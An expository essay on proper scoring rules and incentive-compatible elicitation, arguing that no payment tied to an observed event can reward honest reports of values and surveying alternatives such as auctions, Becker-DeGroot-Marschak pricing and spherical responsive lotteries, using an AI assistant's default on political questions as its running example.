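# Why no proper scoring rule exists for values, and what could replace one

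## What is a proper scoring rule, and what would one for values have to do?

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying or grading people who forecast in probabilities. A forecaster states how likely she thinks it is to rain tomorrow, and the formula turns her number and the actual weather into a payment. The formula is proper if she maximizes her expected payment by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if any other answer would lower it. Meteorologists and experimental economists routinely use such formulas. Public forecasting sites use them too, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) mentions Good Judgment Open and Metaculus as examples.

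Nobody has a comparable formula for values, meaning what people want or judge to be better. If the same forecaster says whether her city should ban cars from its centre, or how an AI model should answer a question about abortion, nothing that happens the next day will show whether she said what she thinks. Elections and public consultations depend on such answers, and AI developers train their models on people's judgements of which outputs are better, yet the people answering often have a reason to distort their answers. Understanding exactly how scoring rules work for probabilities helps show what a remedy would have to do.

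### Paying for a probability

The idea came from the US Weather Bureau. Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system". They worked out which forecast would score well, which was often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed squaring the difference between each stated probability of rain and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not), adding the same figure for "no rain", and averaging the total over many days. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the actual forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42.

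A simpler version gives a score of 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so. She scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it rains and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it stays dry. Given her belief, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she instead claims to be certain of rain, she scores 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.70.

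This holds for any belief p and any report q. Her expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Her report appears only in the last term, which reduces her expected payment unless q equals p.

The other classic formula is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for false certainty has no limit, so someone who says 1.0 and turns out wrong scores minus infinity. Using the probability itself as the score is not proper, though it looks just as sensible. The table shows the expected scores for four different reports by a forecaster who believes 0.7.

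| Report | Quadratic: 1 minus squared error | Logarithmic | Linear: the bare probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Under the linear formula, she should claim certainty whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also reject the linear score for continuous quantities, "despite its intuitive appeal". A well-intentioned rule can still be improper, so its designer has to check the algebra.

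It is a little unclear who first showed that a scoring rule was proper. Brier usually gets the credit, but Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, says he finds Brier's argument hard to follow. Brier's short paper does clearly state a narrower result, that a forecaster who must give the same forecast every day scores best by stating the actual frequency of rain. Beyond that, Brier expected anyone who put down only zeros and ones to learn from experience that "he is fooling nobody but himself". I. J. Good proved the logarithmic score proper soon afterwards. In 1956 John McCarthy published a theorem describing all strictly proper rules, but without a proof. Hendrickson and Buehler supplied a full proof in 1971, the same year that Leonard Savage developed the theory.

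### A menu of bets

McCarthy's theorem can be understood through choices from a menu of bets, an idea due to Savage that Healy (2026) develops one bet at a time in *ExpEcon Methods*. Someone who chooses between 100 dollars if it rains and 100 dollars if it does not reveals only whether her probability of rain is above or below 0.5. If a third option pays 75 dollars for certain, she will bet on rain only if her probability is above 0.75, bet against it only if her probability is below 0.25, and otherwise take the sure money. Each well-chosen addition to the menu narrows the range in which her probability could lie. A strictly proper scoring rule extends this menu to include a separate bet for each possible probability, so that stating a probability amounts to picking a bet.

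On a graph with her belief along the bottom and her expected payment up the side, each bet is a straight line, because its expected value changes at a constant rate as rain becomes more likely. She picks the bet whose line is highest at her belief. The upper edge of all the lines is a convex curve (one that bends upwards), which gives an honest forecaster's expected payment at each belief. Each bet's line touches that curve at the one belief for which the bet is the best choice.

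With the quadratic payment, the curve is G(p) = 1 − p + p². At p = 0.7, its height is 0.79 and its slope is 0.4. The tangent line at that point reaches 0.91 at the right-hand edge, where rain is certain, and 0.51 at the left-hand edge. Those are the two payments worked out earlier. If she claims certainty, the bet she picks is a different tangent, whose height at p = 0.7 is only 0.70.

By the theorem, a rule is strictly proper if and only if it pays people along the tangents of a strictly convex curve, apart from some technicalities about infinite scores. Under such a rule, honesty is the unique best policy. If the curve has a straight stretch, everyone whose belief falls within it can pick the same bet, and the payer can no longer tell them apart. The extreme case is a fixed fee, which pays the same for honesty and lying. Border notes that it still counts as proper, because lying gains nothing.

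All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about getting the largest expected payment. A cautious person who puts rain at 0.8 may still prefer a sure 75 dollars to a bet worth 80 on average. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) points out that a payer who knows how she values money can rescale the payments to cancel her caution. The more common fix, which also goes back to Savage, is to reward her with chances of winning one fixed prize, so that the only possible results are winning it or not. That requires her to treat a 60 percent belief about rain just like a 60 percent chance on a roulette wheel. Healy calls the general evidence for this "pretty negative", though better for scoring rules. Giving a prize only to the top scorer causes a different problem, because a contestant then wants to beat the others and may gamble to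 do it.

So to score beliefs, we already need to know something about what the forecaster values, or find a way around needing to know it. The forecaster must also have no stake in the effects of her report. This is easy to assume for rain, because her forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

### Putting numbers on preferences

Suppose a company has to decide what its AI assistant does by default when users raise contested political questions, such as whether to increase the minimum wage. The assistant could give a balanced summary of the main positions (B), state its own view (V), or refuse to discuss the subject (R). Ana, one of the users, likes B best and R least, and the company wants to know how much she minds V.

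For a while many economists accepted ordinalism, the view that only the order of a person's preferences, not their strength, could have any testable meaning. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the solution to Frank Ramsey and, independently, John von Neumann, who published his version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They measured strength of preference through gambles. Suppose Ana can choose between V for certain and a lottery that yields B with some probability and R otherwise. At a 90 percent chance of B she takes the lottery, and at 30 percent she takes V. Somewhere in between, say at 60 percent, she is indifferent. If we give B the number 1 and R the number 0, then V must equal the value of that lottery, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

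Numbers like these are called utilities. They represent a person's preferences over options and over lotteries among those options. The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 10 and add 20, B, V and R become 30, 26 and 20. The new numbers still imply that she is indifferent at 60 percent, so they describe her preferences exactly as well as the old ones. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in both their zero and the size of a degree.

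Every such change preserves the ratios between differences in utility. The difference between R and V is one and a half times the difference between V and B on both scales (0.6 to 0.4 on the first, 6 to 4 on the second). The claim that V is worth 60 percent as much to Ana as B is not preserved, because the figure is 87 percent on the second scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, ratios measured from zero would be meaningful only if there were a special reason to assign zero to some option. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. A second user whose utilities are also 1, 0.6 and 0 may care about the choice far more than Ana does, or hardly at all.

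### What Ana might be telling the company

"I prefer the balanced summary" can express a personal taste about what Ana wants to see on her own screen. It can also express a preference about a rule that binds everyone, here the default that millions of strangers will get, or a moral judgement, for instance that a company does wrong when it nudges a whole electorate towards its own opinions. These can conflict within one person. Ana might enjoy arguing with an opinionated assistant at home and still want B as the general default. She might also think V morally objectionable and want it anyway, because she expects it to favour her party. Her utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 measure her preferences about the default for everyone.

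Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, made a related distinction between a person's subjective preferences and her ethical preferences, which are the ones she has when she takes an impartial view. Preferences about common rules can be of either kind. Ana may want B for everyone because B annoys her least or because she thinks it is fair to people who disagree with her, and she would give the same survey answer in both cases.

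The difference matters for anyone hoping to reward honesty. A company can satisfy Ana's taste by giving her her own setting, without affecting other users. It can't give her the common default she wants without giving it to everyone else too. If she makes a moral judgement, there may be nothing to give her, because saying that something is wrong is different from asking for something.

Then there is the matter of what could go wrong with her answer. Ana may misreport. She puts V at 0.6 in her own mind and tells the company 0, hoping to sink it. Or she may be sincere and mistaken: she has never used an assistant that states its views, she says 0.6, and a month with one would show her that she can't stand it. An honest report, in the sense that matters for incentives, is one that matches what she takes her values to be, so the sincere mistake still counts as honest. (She may also have no settled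 preference to report, which is a separate trouble.)

Forecasters have both problems too. A forecaster can sincerely believe the chance of rain is 0.7 and still be bad at meteorology. But a scoring rule addresses both problems at once, and Gneiting and Raftery say its role is to encourage people to be careful as well as honest. A forecaster who studies the charts will on average score better than one who guesses, because the rule compares her forecast with the actual weather, which rewards skill as well as sincerity. A scheme for values might stop Ana from exaggerating and still give her no reason to find out what she wants.

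### The specification

With B fixed at 1 and R at 0, Ana's report reduces to one number, v, for the stated view. A scoring rule for values would calculate a payment from v and something the company can observe. Ana's expected payment would have to be highest when she reports her true number, 0.6. The same formula would have to work for every other possible true number, so a neighbour whose number is 0.2 would have to expect the most from reporting 0.2. The payment also could not depend on the choice of scale, so a report of 30, 26 and 20 would have to earn the same as 1, 0.6 and 0. A fixed fee for taking part does not qualify, for the reason Border gives.

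The payment would also have to outweigh Ana's interest in the result. That interest is the main difference between her position and the weather forecaster's. If the company adds up everyone's numbers and V is B's closest rival, Ana can improve B's chances by reporting that V is worthless. A small reward for honesty won't stop her if she cares enough about the default.

Paying Ana 1 − (v − 0.6)² would reward honesty, since she would earn 1 for reporting her true value of 0.6 and only 0.64 for pretending that V is worthless. But the company could calculate this payment only if it already knew the 0.6, and then it would have no need to ask her. The Weather Bureau could pay a forecaster without knowing her true belief because it scored her forecast against the weather, recorded as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Her belief entered only through her own estimate of what she would earn. To score Ana's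 values in the same way, the company would need an event that it can observe and that bears on her 0.6 as rain bears on the forecaster's 0.7, but a short argument shows that no such event exists.

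## Why can no outcome check a statement of values?

Suppose Ana's neighbour Ben uses the same assistant. He ranks the three defaults as she does, but his number for the stated view is 0.2 and hers is 0.6. The company promises to pay each of them a sum S(r, x) that depends only on the number r they report and on an event x that the company will later observe, such as next month's sales, an election or a poll of other users. Ana and Ben read the same news, so they give every possible x the same probability p(x). They also care only about the money, and the same function u gives the value of any sum to each of them.

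Ana's expected gain from reporting r is p(x) · u(S(r, x)), summed over all possible events x. Ben's is the same. The formula does not include her 0.6 or his 0.2, so any report that is best for one of them is also best for the other. If 0.6 is Ana's only best report, it is also Ben's, and he loses by honestly reporting 0.2. This is true whatever formula the company uses for S. The company can avoid penalizing either of them only by making both honest reports equally good. If it does that for every possible value, it is in effect paying a fixed fee.

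Suppose the company tries anyway. It polls its users next month, records x = 1 if most of them like an assistant that states its views and x = 0 if they don't, and pays 1 − (r − x)² for a report of r. Ana and Ben both put the chance of a majority at 0.7, so each expects a payment of 0.79 − (r − 0.7)². That is 0.78 for Ana's honest answer and 0.54 for Ben's, but either could expect 0.79 by reporting 0.7. The company wanted to learn what each of them values, but this rule rewards them both for reporting the same forecast of the poll.

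The event x can be another user's answer rather than a fact about nature, as in peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others. The corresponding condition there is that honesty can be strictly best only if people with different private information also have different expectations about the answers the payer will compare with theirs. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) describe this condition as well known in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*.

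### How the truth gets into a payment

For decades, economists designing auctions and statisticians designing scoring rules proved similar theorems separately. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) covers both in one framework, which shows what a scoring rule for values lacks.

In this model, a person has a private "type" t, which could be a belief or a set of values. She reports a type t′, which may differ from t, and receives a score A(t′, t). The score may depend on her true type even though the payer never sees it. The main requirement is that, for any given report, A must be affine in t, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers that make up her type. If the type is a single number, the graph of A against t is a straight line. The scheme is truthful if A(t′, t) never exceeds A(t, t), and strictly truthful if A(t′, t) is smaller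 whenever t′ differs from t.

Their main theorem extends the tangent picture from the menu of bets to reports that need not be probabilities. A scheme is truthful if and only if there is a convex curve G such that A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t′) · (t − t′), where d(t′) is a slope of G at t′.

For a scoring rule, the type is a probability distribution p, and A(q, p) is the average of the payments S(q, o) over the outcomes o, weighted by p. The true belief determines the weights, as it did for the Weather Bureau's forecaster.

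When a mechanism hands things out, an agent's type is her valuation, which gives the worth to her of each thing she might receive. If she reports t′, she receives f(t′) and pays c(t′), so her payoff when her true type is t is A(t′, t) = t(f(t′)) − c(t′). No event has to be observed. Her payoff depends on her true type because she receives f(t′) herself, and its worth to her is given by t even if she reported something else.

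For example, suppose the company offers a user a month with an opinionated assistant on her own screen, and the month is worth t dollars to her, where t is between 0 and 1. If she reports t′, she gets the month with probability t′ and pays t′²/2. Her expected gain is t · t′ − t′²/2, which equals t²/2 − (t − t′)²/2. Her report affects only the second term, as in the quadratic score for rain, so she does best by reporting t. If the month is worth 60 cents to Ana, she expects to gain 18 cents by saying so and 10 cents by claiming that it is worth 20. If it is worth 20 cents to Ben, the same formula gives him an expected gain of 2 cents for reporting honestly and an expected loss of 6 cents for copying Ana.

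When the framework is applied to money paid on an observed event, with beliefs held fixed and t standing for values alone, A(t′, t) depends only on the report t′. Any report could be someone's true values, so the rule can be truthful only if A is the same for every report. The curve G is then flat, and the payment is again a fixed fee.

One scheme can use both routes. Frongillo and Kash discuss Cai, Mahdian, Mehta and Waggoner's model of a daily-deals website. The site's operator auctions the right to advertise a special offer, and wants to know how much each business values that right and how many customers the offer will attract. The winner gets the advertisement and a scoring-rule contract on the number of customers. Because the winner's payoff depends on its valuation through the advertisement and on its forecast through the contract, the operator can reward honesty about both. The contract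 alone would not reveal what the business wants.

### Three ways out

The proof assumes that everyone values the reward alike, that people with different values can share the same beliefs about x, and that the question is about values. Dropping any of these assumptions avoids the proof's conclusion, but each option has a drawback.

If people value the reward differently, their values directly affect what the payment is worth to them, as with the month of opinionated assistant. Auctions work this way, and so do responsive lotteries, in which a person's stated utilities determine her chances of getting each option. The payer must own something the person wants and be able to give it to her. A shared default is awkward to use this way. Ana cares about the default, so her values already affect what she gains from a report, but they also tempt her to exaggerate. Even when a person cares about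 more than the payment, she may not report honestly unless the mechanism also makes the truthful report the best one for her.

The second way out relies on people's values affecting their beliefs. Someone who loves a thing may expect others to love it too. If so, the payer can offer her bets on what other people will say and infer her values from the bets she takes. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives an example in which two people decide whether to pay for a public good, such as a streetlamp. The lamp is worth 0 or 1 to each of them with equal probability, and each thinks the other has the same valuation with probability 2/3. Suppose they each choose between two bets, Low and High. Low pays $30 if the other person chooses Low and costs $60 if the other chooses High. High pays $30 if the other person chooses High and costs $60 if the other chooses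 Low. As long as the other person chooses honestly, someone with no use for the lamp expects zero from Low (2/3 × 30 − 1/3 × 60) and a loss of $30 from High. For someone who wants the lamp, these expected payoffs are swapped, so each person's choice of bet reveals what they believe about the other's valuation, and from that the payer can infer their own.

Neeman then adds a third type of person, who has no use for the lamp but has the same beliefs as those who want it, and so also takes the High bet. The bets still reveal what people believe, but no bet on the other person's answer can distinguish the people in the High group who would pay for the lamp from those who would not. Free-riding (leaving the other person to pay) therefore returns.

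Neeman, later with Aviad Heifetz, argued that models in which beliefs fully determine preferences are a negligible fraction of all possible models. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* proves instead that such models are typical if people form beliefs about a rich enough set of things and a finite list of numbers can describe each person. "Negligible" and "typical" are mathematical terms here and describe the space of models. On contested political questions, everyday evidence seems to favour Neeman, since two people can easily read the same polls, expect the same result and disagree about whether to welcome it.

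Even when beliefs differ, they may differ too little to be useful. If each person thought the other shared her valuation with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3, keeping the 30-dollar penalty for the wrong bet would require a bet that pays 735 dollars or costs 765. Neeman notes that the necessary stakes grow without limit as the correlation approaches zero, and that such bets stop working if people are cautious, collude or can't afford to lose. A more direct record of Ana's values would work better. If a brain scan gave a reading that was right on average, she would expect a reading of 0.6 and Ben one of 0.2, and the quadratic score would reward both of them for honesty. No such scan exists, and Ana controls the obvious alternative, her later behaviour.

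The third way is to change the question. The company can ask Ana to forecast whether a panel of users will prefer B to V after trying both for a month. It can score her forecast with an ordinary scoring rule because it will observe the panel's verdict. But Ana and Ben may well forecast the same verdict, and then the company will learn no more about their own values than it did from the poll. This approach is useful only if the company wants to know the panel's verdict.

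### Scoring beliefs also takes assumptions about values

A forecaster's attitude to risk can distort her report of a belief, so the contrast between beliefs and values is less clean than it looks so far. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and money is worth its square root to her, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. Under the quadratic score she does best by reporting about 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 reduces the gap between her good and bad payments. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to draw out beliefs, describes experiments in which people's reports fit this pattern.

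No formula for fixed money payments solves this for everyone. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) proves this by considering small changes to an honest report. Raising the report slightly brings in a little more money if it rains and a little less if it stays dry. If honesty is best, the gain and loss must cancel out when she weights them by her belief and by what an extra dollar is worth to her at each payment. But the relative worth of a dollar at two different payments varies from person to person, so a formula that balances for one person won't balance for another with the same belief. It would balance for everybody only if rain and dry weather paid the same, which would leave no bet. The payer observes only the weather, which isn't enough to separate her belief from her attitude to risk.

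One repair, mentioned in section 1, is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. In Schlag and van der Weele's general recipe, the scorer calculates the ordinary score, draws a random number from the range of possible scores, and awards the prize if the score is at least as high as that number. The forecaster's chance of winning then rises and falls with her expected score, so an honest report gives her the best chance of the prize however cautious she is. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) develops a rule of this kind that works for a wide range of forecasts. It is less certain that people behave as the theory predicts. Schlag and van der Weele cite one experiment in which lottery payments made people depart further from risk neutrality, and others in which the payments helped.

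Another repair, also described earlier, is to tailor the payments to the forecaster by paying her the sum whose utility to her equals the ordinary score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, gives the example of someone whose utility is the logarithm of money. Tailoring the logarithmic score to her produces a payment equal to the probability she gave to what happened. This is the linear score, which is proper for her but improper for anyone who simply maximizes money, so whether a rule is proper depends on the forecaster's utility for money.

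Tailoring requires the payer to learn her utility for money beforehand, and even that may not be enough. Many people seem to give small probabilities too much weight in their choices and large ones too little. Carvalho shows that such a person reports her distorted weights instead of her beliefs. Under a standard formula for the distortion, with its parameter set at 0.6, she reports a belief of 0.7 as about 0.53. The payer can correct for this after measuring the distortion. Offerman and colleagues tried something similar in an experiment described in the survey by Schlag and colleagues. They first scored people on throws of two ten-sided dice, where the true probabilities are known, and used the errors to correct later reports. But many people said 0.5 for a range of middling probabilities, and no correction can recover the beliefs behind those answers.

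### When the event changes what money is worth

A deeper difficulty arises when the forecaster cares about the event itself. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a serious illness and may recover within a year. An experimenter wants to know how likely she thinks his recovery is. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, perhaps because they could travel together.

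Suppose she believes his chances of recovery are even, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her if he recovers. Under the quadratic score her best report is 2/3, because she cares more about being paid well if he recovers. Caution doesn't explain this, because Tsakas assumes that within either future every dollar is worth the same to her. Paying her in lottery tickets doesn't help, because the prize is also worth more to her if he recovers. Her report is distorted because the value of the payment depends on whether he recovers. Hoping for his recovery would not distort it by itself, because the happiness his recovery brought her would be the same whatever she reported.

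More bets of the same kind won't separate her probability for an event from what money is worth to her in that event, because her choices reveal only the product of the two. If we double one and halve the other, she makes all the same choices. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that the usual way of inferring probabilities from choices relies on a tacit convention that utility doesn't depend on the event. Leonard Savage acknowledged the problem in a letter to Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

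Tsakas's own solution is to ask the wife about her husband's treatment instead of his recovery. The husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The experimenter asks the wife how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way and a scoring rule works normally. If she answers 0.8 and 0.4, she must give recovery an overall chance of 0.25 to match the known 50 percent, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.10, her estimate of his chance of recovery without the drug.

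The method also relies on assumptions, for instance that she believes the placebo makes no difference and accepts the 50 percent figure. Tsakas compares the method to the standard practice in statistics of replacing an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend.

So beliefs and values are entangled, and the payer has to pin down either one to measure the other. The two cases differ in what is then left over. Lottery tickets, tailored rules and the drug trial all take the forecaster's values out of the calculation, leaving an event (rain, or which pill he took) that she expects to a greater or lesser degree. The company can easily take Ana's beliefs out by using a roulette wheel whose odds everyone knows, but the wheel will stop in the same places for her and for Ben. To learn how their values differ, the company has to attach prizes to the wheel that they value differently.

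A scoring procedure can get people to report some values honestly. Holt (1979), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions and Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, found that swapping the roles of probability and utility turns a scoring procedure for beliefs into one that leads a cautious person to reveal the utilities she uses in risky choices. She is honest because her report determines which gamble she gets, and people with different utilities want different gambles. This is the first of the three ways around the problem, and it keeps the mathematics of scoring rules almost intact.

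### What if moral claims are true or false?

A moral realist, who holds that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, may object to this. Suppose Ana says it is wrong for a company to nudge voters towards the company's opinions. A realist would say that her judgement is a belief about a matter of fact, and that scoring rules were designed to assess beliefs.

Suppose the realist is right about this, and Ana gives the claim a probability of 0.7. To score her, the company needs some chance of finding out whether the claim is true, but the chance can be small. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, scoring rules keep their properties when the payer multiplies them by a constant, such as the probability that a check will take place. Under the quadratic score, Ana's expected score is 0.79 if she reports honestly and 0.70 if she claims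 certainty, so honesty gives her an advantage of 0.09. If the company has a one in a hundred chance of finding out the truth, the advantage falls to 0.0009, and the company can restore it by making the payments a hundred times larger. If the chance is zero, no increase in the payments helps. The truth must also come out while someone can still pay. For example, an employee who tells her firm that it will go bankrupt can't expect a reward if she turns out to be right.

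The original proof applies almost unchanged to the realist's case. Suppose two people disagree about the moral fact but agree about everything the company will ever observe. Both expect the same payment for any given report, so the same reports are best for both, even if moral truths exist.

The realist could propose paying out when philosophers or a panel of careful judges settle the question. The company would then be paying Ana to forecast their verdict. Her forecast will partly reflect her own moral view if she thinks the judges are good at finding moral truths, but it will reflect her view of fashion if she thinks they follow it. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths could earn just as much by forecasting the verdict equally well. The company would need some other reason to trust the judges.

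Realism also helps little when Ana is reporting a taste. If she says she would rather have the balanced summary on her own screen, the company can give it to her, but it has no further truth to discover about what everyone ought to prefer.

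## Can one person's values be drawn out by giving her what she chooses?

Giving a person what she chooses can draw out her values if she is the only one being asked and somebody can provide what she picks. The last section's scheme for selling Ana a month with an opinionated assistant worked this way, but few people would agree to pay by its formula. Experimental economists use a simpler version, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964.

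### Naming a price

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, Ana names the most she would pay for the month. The company then draws a price at random, say between zero and one dollar, so her number doesn't affect the price. If the price is below her number, she buys the month at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

Suppose the month is worth 60 cents to her. If she says 40, the lie matters only if the price is between 40 and 60 cents, in which case she misses a bargain. If she says 80, it matters only if the price is between 60 and 80 cents, in which case she overpays. When every price is equally likely, a report of t′ dollars gives her the month with probability t′ and costs her t′²/2 on average, so this is the same scheme as in the last section.

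Either lie costs her only 2 cents on average, so she has little reason to think hard about her answer. In a laboratory experiment by Späth (2023), participants could sell a virtual object whose value everybody knew, so they could in principle work out the best answer. Very few gave it, although participants with more valuable objects did ask for more.

The procedure also assumes that Ana knows what the month is worth to her. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that when learning about a product takes effort, a company can do worse by using people's answers than by relying on what everyone believed beforehand. As a remedy, the paper has each participant predict the average price the group will name before naming her own, and she is paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. People then have a reason to study the product for as long as this helps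 them predict the average. In favourable cases, their remaining mistakes are unrelated to one another and cancel out. This recovers the population's average value but not Ana's own, and it assumes a planner with an unlimited budget. The paper also proves that no mechanism can give the same guarantees for some other useful figures, such as how many people would buy at a given price.

### Paying for one decision out of many

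Experimenters often present the procedure as a kind of auction, which subjects find confusing. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) recommends a list of simple choices instead. The first row offers a cheeseburger or 1 cent, the second offers a cheeseburger or 2 cents, and so on for 2,000 rows, up to 20 dollars. To save time, the subject only says at which amount she would switch from the burger to the money. The experimenter uses that amount to fill in her other answers, then draws one row at random and gives her what she chose in it.

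Paying out every row would distort the answers, because people would choose a bundle instead of judging each row separately. In an example from Ohio State University, someone who hates risk has to choose several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. She may take the stock every time, because a portfolio of many stocks can be fairly safe, and her answers would then wrongly suggest that she likes risk.

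If only one row counts, the subject can answer each row as if it were the only one. Healy proves this by comparing a set of honest answers with one that contains a lie in, say, the third row of six. If the die picks any other row, she gets the same thing either way. If it picks the third, the lie gets her the option she likes less. So lying can only hurt her, whatever she thinks of the odds and however cautious she is. Healy assumes only that she never prefers a gamble that turns out the same or worse in every case.

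Even that mild assumption can fail in practice. Healy reports an experiment he ran with Alexander Brown in which subjects answered truthfully when each row of the list had its own screen and the rows came in random order, but not when the whole list was on one screen. He suspects that people treat a list as a single decision. He still recommends the list, because thousands of separate screens are impractical and the distorted answers in that experiment happened to be right on average.

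The experimenter must also fix the list of offers in advance. If she instead raises the offers one at a time and stops when the subject switches, the subject can gain by lying, as *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows. Suppose the choice is between a sure sum, rising in steps of 10 cents, and a coin flip for a dollar, which the subject values at 50 cents. If the subject honestly switches at 50 cents, the experiment ends with five rows, each worth 50 cents to her. If she pretends to prefer the coin flip until the offer reaches a dollar, there are ten rows, nine worth 50 cents and one worth a dollar, for an average of 55 cents. With a fixed list of ten rows, she would average 65 cents by being honest and 55 by pretending. The paper also offers solutions, including a payment based only on the final decision, which keeps honesty the best strategy while the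 questions quickly narrow down the answer. An AI company whose survey chose each question based on the last answer would need something similar.

The list measures utilities if it offers chances instead of dollar amounts. Suppose Ana's numbers for the assistant on her own screen match those for the common default: 1 for the balanced summary (B), 0.6 for the stated view (V) and 0 for refusal (R). In each row she chooses between a month of V and a gamble with a p percent chance of a month of B and a month of R otherwise. She switches at 60 percent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this gamble to define utility, and here the stakes are a real month with the assistant.

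The list converts Ana's one number into a probability for each option. If every row is equally likely, answering honestly gives her V with probability 0.60, B with probability 0.32 and R with probability 0.08, for an expected utility of 0.68. Claiming that V is worthless to her would give her B or R with equal probability, for an expected utility of 0.50. She therefore does better by being honest than by telling this lie, although honesty gives her B, her favourite, less than a third of the time.

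### Responsive lotteries

Feige and Tennenholtz worked out the general theory of such schemes in *Responsive Lotteries* (2010). In a responsive lottery, a person reports a number for each option, a published formula (the lottery rule) converts the numbers into chances that add up to 1, and she receives whichever option is drawn. No money changes hands. They call a rule "truthful dominant" if, for everyone who cares which option she gets, her true utilities are the only report that maximizes her expected utility. Reports that differ only in zero point and unit count as the same.

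Giving Ana the option with her highest number fails this test. She loses nothing by being honest, but (1, 0.6, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.99, 0) all get her B for certain, so the company learns only that B is her favourite. Making the chances proportional to her numbers is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. An honest report would give her B with probability 0.625 and V with probability 0.375, but she could get B for certain by reporting (1, 0, 0). The linear score for probabilities also rewards exaggeration.

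The spherical rule avoids both problems. Every lottery over the three defaults corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners represent B, V or R for certain, and at the centre each has a chance of one third. Now draw the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. It touches each side at the midpoint, where one default has no chance and the other two are equally likely. Ana can have any lottery on this circle and no others. (With four options the circle becomes a sphere.)

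Her utilities give a direction from the centre. Their average is 0.533, and subtracting it from each utility leaves 0.467 for B, 0.067 for V and −0.533 for R. These three numbers form an arrow of length 0.712. The company moves from the centre in the arrow's direction until it reaches the circle, whose radius is 1/√6, or 0.408. B's chance is therefore 1/3 + 0.408 × 0.467/0.712 = 0.601, and the same calculation gives 0.372 for V and 0.027 for R. With n options, each has a chance of 1/n at the centre, and the radius is 1/√(n(n − 1)).

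The proof that honesty is best follows from the picture. At any point on the circle, Ana's expected utility is

0.533 + 0.712 × 0.408 × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the direction of her true utilities and the direction of that point. Her report can change only θ. The cosine is largest when θ is zero, so her best point is the one that her true utilities point to, and no other point does as well. Honesty gives her 0.533 + 0.291 = 0.824. The exaggerated report (1, 0, 0) points about 37 degrees away and gives her 0.767.

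The table shows the results of four reports for Ana and for Ben, whose true number for V is 0.2. All four reports put B at 1 and R at 0.

| Number reported for V | Chance of B | Chance of V | Chance of R | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.767 | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0.661 | 0.224 | 0.115 | 0.795 | 0.706 |
| 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.372 | 0.027 | 0.824 | 0.675 |
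| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Ana does best at 0.6 and Ben at 0.2, which no payment based on an outside event could achieve. The scale of a report doesn't matter either. If Ana reports 30, 26 and 20, the arrow is ten times longer but points the same way, so she gets the same lottery.

The rule works because a circle is a smooth curve with no flat stretches, so every direction has its own furthest point. If Ana could choose from the whole triangle, she would always pick a corner, and everyone with the same favourite would pick the same corner. Feige and Tennenholtz note that ellipses and egg shapes would also work. Frongillo and Kash fit these lotteries into the same framework as scoring rules.

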